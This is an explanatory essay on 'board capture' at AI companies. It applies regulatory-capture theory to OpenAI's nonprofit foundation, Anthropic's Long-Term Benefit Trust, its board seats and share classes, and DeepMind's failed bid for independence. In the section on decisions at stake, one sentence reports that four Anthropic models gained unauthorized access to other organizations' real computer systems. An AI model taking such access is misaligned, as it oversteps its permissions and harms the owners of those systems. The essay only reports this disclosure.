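# Board capture: how funders and investors gain control over the bodies that oversee AI companies

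## Boards, trusts and the investors behind AI companies

Board capture occurs when the people who oversee a company regularly serve a party they should judge or be independent of, instead of the purpose of their office. The idea comes from the study of companies and regulators. It matters for artificial intelligence because two of the firms that build the most capable AI systems have set up bodies to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors. Both companies also depend on money and computing power from outside parties that stand to gain or lose from the boards' decisions.

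Here, an overseer is any board, trust, committee or outside body whose job is to check a company's safety or public-interest decisions. A funder is an outside party whose money, credit or computing power a company or an overseer depends on.

### The board and the people who choose it

A corporation's board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large transactions and supervises the managers, who do the daily work.

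Shareholders elect the directors, normally at a yearly meeting and with one vote per share. Each seat usually goes to the candidate with the most votes, so a shareholder with 51% of the votes can fill every seat. But a company can issue several share classes, which are categories of stock with their own voting and economic rights, so that one investor supplies most of the capital while another picks the board. Anthropic's large commercial partners, for example, hold a class that carries almost no votes.

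Boards hand some subjects, such as the accounts or executive pay, to small committees of directors, who study them and then either report back or make the decision themselves. A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but cannot vote. Investors often ask for an observer when they want information without a director's legal responsibilities. Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, although it has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023.

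Every director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty in the interests of certain people. The organization's legal form determines who those people are.

### Four legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the directors work for the stockholders. They may spend money on safety or turn down a profitable product if they can connect the choice to the company's long-term value.

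A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must consider other interests too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

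The PBC form gives directors legal room to consider harm to outsiders, for example when they decide whether to deploy an AI system, but it does not make them accountable to those outsiders. Anthropic pointed out this gap in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* when it explained why it wanted something more. Shareholders still elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise, and those who want growth can elect directors who will give it more weight.

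A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors commonly choose their own successors. It can earn money, but it cannot pay the surplus to the people who control it. It can also own or control a for-profit company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business and takes investors' money. Buying shares in OpenAI Group does not give an investor a vote on who sits on the Foundation's board.

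The purpose trust is the least familiar of the forms. In most trusts, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they do it badly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that trustees of a purpose trust instead manage the property to achieve a purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of Anthropic stock that carries no economic rights but has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no beneficiaries to press them for money or to sue them for neglecting the job, so much depends on whom the trust's terms allow to enforce it.

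### Why AI companies depend on outside capital

The largest expense in building advanced AI is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train models and run them for customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have ample money and long credit histories to draw on. Younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI lack these, as Muppidi and Huang point out in *Future in motion*, and have to rely on others.

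They also have to commit to spending years ahead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by September 30, 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running until 2045. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of sales at that pace, though sales have been growing very fast and Anthropic is betting that they will keep growing. Much of the sum is hard to escape. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that an earlier draft of the prospectus, when the total was $518 billion, described about 80 percent of it as non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage.

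Anthropic has since completed its initial public offering. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, with about $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price.

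The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand. It was in no danger of running out of cash that month. The proceeds of the two November sales bring the total to about $249 billion, a little over a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Customers, lenders and investors will have to supply the rest.

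OpenAI's need is more immediate. Its revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss, which excludes the cost of paying employees in stock, was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in. Investors have covered the difference. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. By March the round had grown to $122 billion.

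In its next round, OpenAI hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, but later cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. In early November it collected a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, and their totals vary. Still, OpenAI loses money every quarter and has just had to lower its asking price, so it has good reason to care what its investors think.

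Many of the investors are also suppliers. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang. Both companies also resell Claude and develop competing models. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic earned 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A funder in this position may have influence through its contracts even if it has no vote.

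### The decisions at stake

An overseer's independence matters most when safety and revenue conflict, most clearly in decisions about releasing a new model. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). So companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety, at least temporarily.

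A company may also have to decide whether to slow or pause training, before it has a product to sell. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had earlier read the prospectus as making a more limited commitment, that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry did so. The two positions are compatible, since a company can delay a particular unsafe model while refusing to fall behind its rivals. A board or trust is there to check the company's judgement about which situation it is in.

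Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems, and that it had notified those affected, Financial Express reported. Reporting such incidents promptly helps the victims and other developers. But it may also lead to lawsuits, attract regulators' attention and worry customers, so managers can be tempted to wait.

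As a rough example, suppose Anthropic's directors hold back a finished model for one month in early 2027. Under its agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, Anthropic expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That monthly bill is more than five times Anthropic's operating loss for the whole third quarter. Not all of that money would be wasted, because the chips could keep running older Claude models. In a long pause, Anthropic might also be able to cut the bill, since CNA described an earlier, smaller version of these agreements as largely cancelable on 90 days' notice.

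Shareholders could also lose through a lower stock price. Each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. If news of the delay took 5 percent off the offering price of $83, Amazon would lose nearly $8 billion on paper. Its position as a supplier would hardly change, because Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 however much it uses. A safety decision may therefore affect a funder quite differently as a shareholder than as a supplier.

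Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its governance may produce decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests and lower the value of their stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who read the warning before buying have less ground for complaint later, but it does not stop them from selling or pressing for a different decision.

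### Five companies compared

OpenAI's largest outside shareholders are Microsoft and SoftBank. Microsoft held 27 percent in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, though later share sales may have reduced that figure. SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion by October 2026 for a stake of about 13 percent, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). Amazon holds 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7 percent after the offering, both in non-voting stock, Asianet Newsable reported.

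Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with SpaceX in 2026. xAI had raised $20 billion in a funding round that included $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, Nairametrics reported. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, raising $85.7 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who oversees safety | Largest funders |
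|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | LTBT elects a majority; stockholders, chiefly the founders, elect the rest | The board; the LTBT acts through its choice of directors | Amazon, Google, public shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders | Google's management and Alphabet's board | Alphabet, from its own revenue |
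| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Meta's management and board | Meta's own revenue and borrowing |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, chiefly Musk | SpaceX's management and board | SpaceX and its public shareholders |

No nonprofit or purpose trust oversees Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Their boards may well fail to restrain a founder or parent company, but they have no separate safety mandate for an outside investor to weaken. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more independence and depend more on other companies' money, so they are the main test cases for capture by funders.

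## What counts as capture of a board

### Stigler and the regulated industries

The idea of capture grew out of an argument about why governments regulate business. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. Many economists had previously assumed that regulators existed to protect the public.

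A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out its competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer protection from competitors to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that took a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new major carrier since 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because each voter loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while each protected firm gains a lot.

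Stigler also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances, which is where trucks took the most business from them. This pattern suggests that the railroads influenced the limits, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, give another possible explanation. Thinly populated states tend to have longer rail journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only about the public might have set much the same limits.

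Writers before Stigler had described regulators who served the industries they regulated, and he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note. He added an explanation based on incentives. He thought it pointless to preach to railroad commissioners, since they would keep serving the railroads until someone changed who supported and rewarded them. Anyone who wants to predict how a company's board will behave can likewise start by asking who appoints the directors and who can remove them.

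### Carpenter and Moss's definition

By the 2008 financial crisis, commentators were blaming capture for almost every failure of regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that few of them had looked hard at the evidence. Commentators often cited an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to adopt the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is one interested man's prediction, not evidence of what the commissioners later did.

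Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove it, an investigator must define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The investigator must also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because firms can also benefit from a mistake, a coincidence or a good rule. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

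The definition covers many methods. Firms may offer officials jobs, or threaten them with lawsuits and political trouble. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, officials absorb an industry's way of thinking without noticing. Carpenter and Moss also use the term corrosive capture for cases where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the closest parallel to the capture of an AI company's board, since the main worry is that directors will allow something they should have stopped.

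For a board, though, requiring intent seems too strict. Suppose directors go easy on safety because they fear losing a cloud supplier's goodwill, although the supplier has never asked them for anything. This undermines the purpose of their office just as much as if the supplier had threatened them. It makes more sense to treat board capture as a state that can exist whether or not anyone set out to cause it. The favored party's interest must still be affecting the board's decisions, or any investor who happened to benefit from them would count as a captor. Proof of intent remains useful for assigning blame and choosing a remedy.

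Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. In the book's conclusion, they say that most regulatory systems probably suffer from weak capture, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

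A weakly captured safety board might approve a few models that it should have delayed but still stop the most dangerous one. A strongly captured board would be worse than no board, because customers and lawmakers would worry less about a model once the board had approved it. Olney had recommended the railroad commission because he expected it to reassure the public in much the same way.

### From regulators to boards

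Railroads and airlines had to influence their regulators from outside, but a company's managers are much closer to the board that supervises them. They prepare its papers, attend its meetings and often suggest its new members.

The most prominent account of what can follow when a board is captured is *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (2003), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried. An agency problem arises when people manage something for others and may favor themselves. Boards are supposed to reduce it by designing pay that rewards executives for serving shareholders well. Bebchuk and Fried argue that in companies with many small shareholders, directors do not really bargain at arm's length with executives, who influence their own pay. That pay is then partly a result of the agency problem it was meant to solve.

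Core, Guay and Thomas, who reviewed the argument, explain that it rests largely on management's control over who gets nominated as a director. A director who got the seat through the chief executive will be reluctant to refuse the chief executive a raise. On this theory, the only limit on the chief executive's pay is outrage, for instance among shareholders who notice how high it is.

Other scholars reject the theory, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Executive Compensation* (2019) challenges it on theoretical and empirical grounds. High pay alone is weak evidence, since a board that bargained hard might also pay a lot for an executive whom rivals wanted. But the dispute is about how often managers dominate boards and how much that costs, not about whether people tend to go easy on those who chose them.

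A board's purpose is also clearer than a regulator's. Regulators are meant to serve the public interest, which people disagree about, whereas the law or a company's charter usually states what directors are for. In an ordinary corporation, directors do their job by following the stockholders' wishes, so a board that follows the chief executive's wishes against the stockholders has been captured. If the company also gives its board a safety mission, the stockholders can capture it too.

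### Control, persuasion and weakness

Investors often control a board openly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually insist on board seats and often hold most of the votes. They can then replace the senior managers or sell the company. At the start-up NetScaler, one venture firm eventually owned 60 percent and the founder 3 percent. The founder lost control, but nobody captured the board, because it was supposed to answer to the stockholders. It would be capture if investors used their seats to soften a committee whose rules required it to put safety first, even if every vote was legal.

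An investor may also change directors' minds with a good argument. Reiss (2014) objects that calling a close relationship between regulator and industry "capture" condemns it in advance and hides its benefits, because a regulator needs much of what the industry knows. The objection is fair for AI companies too, because their engineers know far more about their models than any outside director does. To help distinguish persuasion from capture, one can ask whether the directors would have accepted the same argument from somebody with no money at stake, and whether they listened to anyone who disagreed.

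Directors and investors may agree from the start. A director can sincerely believe that people benefit when a company releases its models quickly. But that sincerity is less reassuring if an investor searched for a director with that belief, because the investor then has a dependable vote without having to apply pressure.

Captured directors keep making mistakes that help the same party, while mistakes made through incompetence should help different parties at different times. Capture and incompetence can overlap, because directors who do not understand the subject will rely on the managers' papers and so tend to err in the managers' favor.

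Finally, a board can recognize a danger and object to it but fail to stop it. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days. They may have lacked power without being captured. The two problems need different remedies, because adding independent directors will do little for a board whose decisions can be ignored, while directors who do not want to act will not use stronger legal powers.

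### Protection against one captor may help another

Investors can offer or withhold the next round of funding, and suppliers can do much the same with chips and credit. Donors have influence when a nonprofit oversees a company and has little income of its own. Founders often have both votes and the staff's loyalty. Managers decide much of what the board sees. One party can hold several of these positions. Amazon, for example, is both a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it.

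This makes it hard to protect a board from everybody. Non-voting stock prevents Amazon and Google from electing Anthropic's directors, but it strengthens whoever does have votes, including the founders. Bebchuk and Fried, by contrast, wanted to make directors less dependent on managers and more dependent on shareholders. That may be good advice for an ordinary company, but at a company with a safety mission it could give control of the board to the people whose influence the mission was meant to limit.

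A nonprofit board that chooses its own successors faces no pressure from shareholders. But it may still rely on the chief executive for information and for introductions to possible new members, and no shareholder can object if the board and the executive become too close. Calling a director "independent" therefore means little without saying whom the director is independent of.

### What evidence would show capture

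The best evidence of capture would be what the same board would have decided if the suspected captor had wanted the opposite. Nobody can observe that, but an investigator could compare similar decisions in which the captor had more or less to lose, or give the board's papers to outside experts and ask what they would have decided. Both methods are difficult at an AI company because it makes only a few major releases a year, each model differs from the last, and the board's papers are confidential. The experts might also already know how the release turned out, which would make the right decision look more obvious than it was.

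A long run of decisions is more informative than a single one, but a search for patterns can still mislead. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that people who look for the winners from a policy are virtually certain to find some. Managers also learn what their directors will reject and stop proposing it, so a strict board may approve nearly everything it sees, just as a captured board would.

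An investigator could also look at what happens to directors who object. If they lose their committee seats, stop receiving board papers or fail to win another term, their colleagues will conclude that objecting is punished. But directors leave for many ordinary reasons, and those who leave after a quarrel may have promised not to discuss it. The most thorough capture would leave no evidence of this kind, because the funder or investor would have chosen directors who never object.

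Capture is hard to measure even in government agencies, as ProMarket notes, and agencies usually publish far more of their reasoning than company boards do. An outsider can rarely prove that a board is captive, but can more realistically look for several kinds of evidence that all suggest capture and are difficult to explain otherwise.

### Two imaginary boards

A board can be captured even if all its decisions turn out well. Suppose a board approves every model its company wants to release, and every model is safe. The directors may have studied each model and found nothing wrong, or they may have approved whatever the company sent them. In the second case they were serving the company all along, and were lucky that it never sent them an unsafe model.

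Telling a captured board from a careful one by its approval record alone takes a long time. If nine proposals in ten deserve approval, a careful board that never makes a mistake will still approve ten in a row about 35 percent of the time. That chance falls below 5 percent only after 29 straight approvals, and an AI company might need many years to make that many important releases. Looking at how the directors work is quicker, for example whether they ask for more tests or send back unclear reports. A company could also give its board a deliberately flawed safety report to see whether anyone notices, though the directors might resent the test.

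A board might block models only when delay would cost the company almost nothing. Suppose it reviews ten equally dangerous models, and delay would cost almost nothing for five of them and a billion dollars each for the others. If the board blocks the first five and approves the rest, it looks independent because it has refused half the models, but it has given way every time the company had much to lose. Comparing its decisions on equally dangerous models would reveal this pattern, which a count of refusals would miss.

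Directors of a public benefit corporation are supposed to consider shareholders' financial interests, so they may reasonably accept a little more risk when delay is very expensive. But if no danger, however great, ever outweighs a large sum of money, that suggests capture. If a committee's rules require it to consider only safety, any allowance for cost is a sign of capture.

A board's refusal is stronger evidence of its independence when it costs the company money. OpenAI gave up some revenue when it held back a model in late September 2026. But managers who feared lawsuits or bad publicity might have done the same without any overseer, so the decision is better evidence of the company's caution than of its board's independence.

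### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

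Google's refusal to give up control of DeepMind was not capture. As the owner, Google was entitled to keep control, and there had never been an independent overseer for it to capture. Even so, a weakly captured board with real powers might have protected the public better than no independent board.

The ethics board is a harder case. If Google meant it as an internal check, executives who reviewed their own company's work were doing part of their job. If it was supposed to judge the company independently, most of its members depended on Google from the start. Such dependence makes capture likely, but to establish capture, an outsider would need to know what the board approved and refused, including whether it ever stopped something Google badly wanted.

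It is also unclear whether the founders' plan would have produced better oversight. A nonprofit structure would have weakened Google's hold, but if the founders had chosen the new directors, they might have ended up supervising themselves. Much of what outsiders know about such negotiations comes from participants with reputations to protect. For instance, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* describes a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and on conversations with others.

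In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind had no independent board for Google to consult, because its founders' bid for independence had failed.

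## Choosing the overseers: appointment power and Anthropic's trust

An independent board needs people to select, reappoint and remove its members. Whoever selects directors can choose people who already agree with them. A director who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, especially near the end of the current one. If someone can remove a director at any time, the director has a reason to please them before every vote.

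Separating these powers can weaken them. American presidents choose federal judges but cannot remove them, and judges have often ruled against the presidents who chose them. In an ordinary company, shareholders formally hold all three powers, but they usually vote for the candidates the existing board proposes.

### How success can weaken a board

In their 1998 paper *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explained how a board can become weak even if nobody behaves badly. In the model, the directors do not know at first how able their chief executive is, so they estimate it from the company's early results. If the results are bad enough, they replace the chief executive with someone of unknown ability.

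If the board keeps the chief executive, the two negotiate over pay and new directors. Chief executives prefer directors who will not look too closely, because anything the board learns might lead to their dismissal. After the new directors join, the board decides how much effort to put into studying the chief executive's work, and a more independent board puts in more. It then revises its estimate of the chief executive, whom it dismisses if a replacement now seems likely to do better.

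Good results give the chief executive bargaining power. Suppose that after several good years, the directors expect the chief executive to earn the company $150 million a year and a replacement to earn it $100 million. The company would lose $50 million a year if the chief executive left, so the directors will concede something worth up to that much to prevent it. The concession may include higher pay and a friendlier board.

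Hermalin and Weisbach's model therefore predicts that a board becomes less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and that companies add independent directors after bad results. Bebchuk and Fried thought directors barely bargain with executives at all. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, directors do bargain, but they still give up some scrutiny to keep a valuable chief executive.

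The directors in the model judge a chief executive's ability from earnings, which are a poor guide to how carefully a company handles dangerous products. This is worrying for a company with a safety mission, because a chief executive who makes it a lot of money could end up with a weaker board just as its AI models become powerful enough to need stronger oversight.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

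In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen looked for this kind of weakness. They counted a director as co-opted if the director joined the board after the current chief executive took office, since the chief executive had probably influenced the choice. In their sample of large, medium-sized and small American companies from the S&P 1500 between 1996 and 2010, co-opted directors made up a little under half of the average board.

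The larger the share of co-opted directors on a board, the less the chief executive's job depended on the company's performance. Chief executives with more co-opted directors were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more.

Independence in the usual sense did not solve the problem. Coles and colleagues found that the share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better guide to how closely a board monitored than the share who were independent. On a board of ten with eight independent directors, five of whom joined after the chief executive, the first share is 30 percent and the second is 80 percent.

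The pattern might instead arise because successful chief executives stay longer, which lets them accumulate co-opted directors and gives their boards less reason to dismiss them. Coles and colleagues allowed for this and also examined a change that chief executives had not chosen. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors, so their boards became both more independent and more co-opted. The results still pointed toward weaker monitoring. That makes loyalty a more likely explanation, although no study of this kind can show how a particular director would have voted under a different chief executive.

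Coles and colleagues found that the most effective outside directors were those who joined before the chief executive took office. Anthropic has none, because Dario Amodei has led it since its founding in 2021 and all its outside directors joined later. The same is true of any company whose founder has run it from the start. The measure uses directors' arrival dates as a rough proxy for who chose them, but at Anthropic a trust has chosen most of the outside directors.

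### Why Anthropic wanted a new kind of stockholder

When Anthropic explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it began by noting that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with the company over prices and terms, but a member of the public harmed by an AI system usually has no contract with its maker and cannot negotiate in this way. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones, both good and bad. It therefore created the Trust as a stockholder that would choose directors with the public in mind.

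Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, the year it was founded, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan, and turned the committee into a trust.

Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere with ordinary business decisions, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together. It was thinking of extreme events. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from foreign governments, even if a rival got to market first.

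The trust can act only through the directors it elects. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found the same limit in the 2026 prospectus.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could.

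Hadfield seems to be right about the legal mechanics. A trust that elects most of a board can fill it with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would first have to find such people, and those directors would have to weigh the shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors had no duty to promote. These requirements make a sudden dismissal less likely at Anthropic, but they would also slow a dismissal that the company needed.

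### Trustees who choose one another

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews. They were Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; and three leaders of charitable organizations, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah became chair.

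Anthropic chose the first trustees, who would select its directors, and said that the trustees would elect future trustees themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easy to replace someone who does little work. But a trustee who falls out with the others can also lose the position within a year, and people who elect their own colleagues tend to choose people they already trust. A board that picked the first trustees well has therefore influenced the choice of later ones too, even without any right to appoint them.

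Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust's single share earns them nothing and that they cannot sell it. An early product release therefore does not make them richer. Company directors, by contrast, often receive stock as pay. Anthropic did not say in its 2023 announcement how much trustees would be paid or who would pay them. A large fee from the company could make a trustee reluctant to lose the position, even without stock.

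The trust was slow to replace its members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, but the trust didn't elect a new trustee until June 2025, when it chose Richard Fontaine, who ran a national security think tank. It later added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. According to Anthropic, Shah said the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between countries. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had added Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, through the 2008 financial crisis.

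None of the three is a technical expert on AI, though they are distinguished people and nothing in their careers suggests that they would do whatever Anthropic's management or investors wanted. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Bernanke, for example, should recognize a reckless financial plan, but he would probably need help to tell whether a safety test had been too easy for the model that passed it.

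The trustees' main task is to pick directors, so they do not have to assess models themselves, but they need enough technical knowledge to tell which candidates could. Otherwise they will depend on recommendations, and the best-informed people they know may well work at Anthropic.

### A majority that lasted less than seven weeks

The trust gained board seats in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised money. In December 2023 it could elect one of five directors. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

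On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's appointees a majority on the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion. The deadline was still almost a year and a half away. But the stages in which the trust gained appointment power also depended on fundraising, and Anthropic had raised enormous sums by then, so the trust may have had the right to a majority long before it used it.

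The trust soon lost its majority when Jay Kreps, one of its four appointees, resigned in May. It had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), which left one of the board's seven seats empty. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Narasimhan and, as loops inferred by elimination, the former White House official Chris Liddell.

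With every seat filled, the trust's appointees could win any vote by four to three if they agreed. With one of their seats empty, they could only tie three to three if the other directors voted together against them. The company's rules let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust's appointees would then lose.

Under an exception to the rule, the chief executive could not break a tie when he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would surely count as a conflict, but a decision to delay a profitable model might not, even for a chief executive who owned a great deal of the company's stock. The tie-break was therefore most likely to apply to the kind of safety decision for which Anthropic had created the trust.

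There is no public evidence that the directors voted in blocs or that any vote was tied. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by naming a director. Their delay suggests that they either found the seat hard to fill or did not think holding the majority was urgent. It does not look like capture, because nobody outside the trust is known to have caused it.

### The five classes of stock

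Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve a special class of stock for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus it filed on October 26 describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one was for sale.

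| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Economic rights | Special features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes | The class sold to the public |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
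| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | Helps elect the directors whom the trust does not |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Does not elect the ordinary directors |

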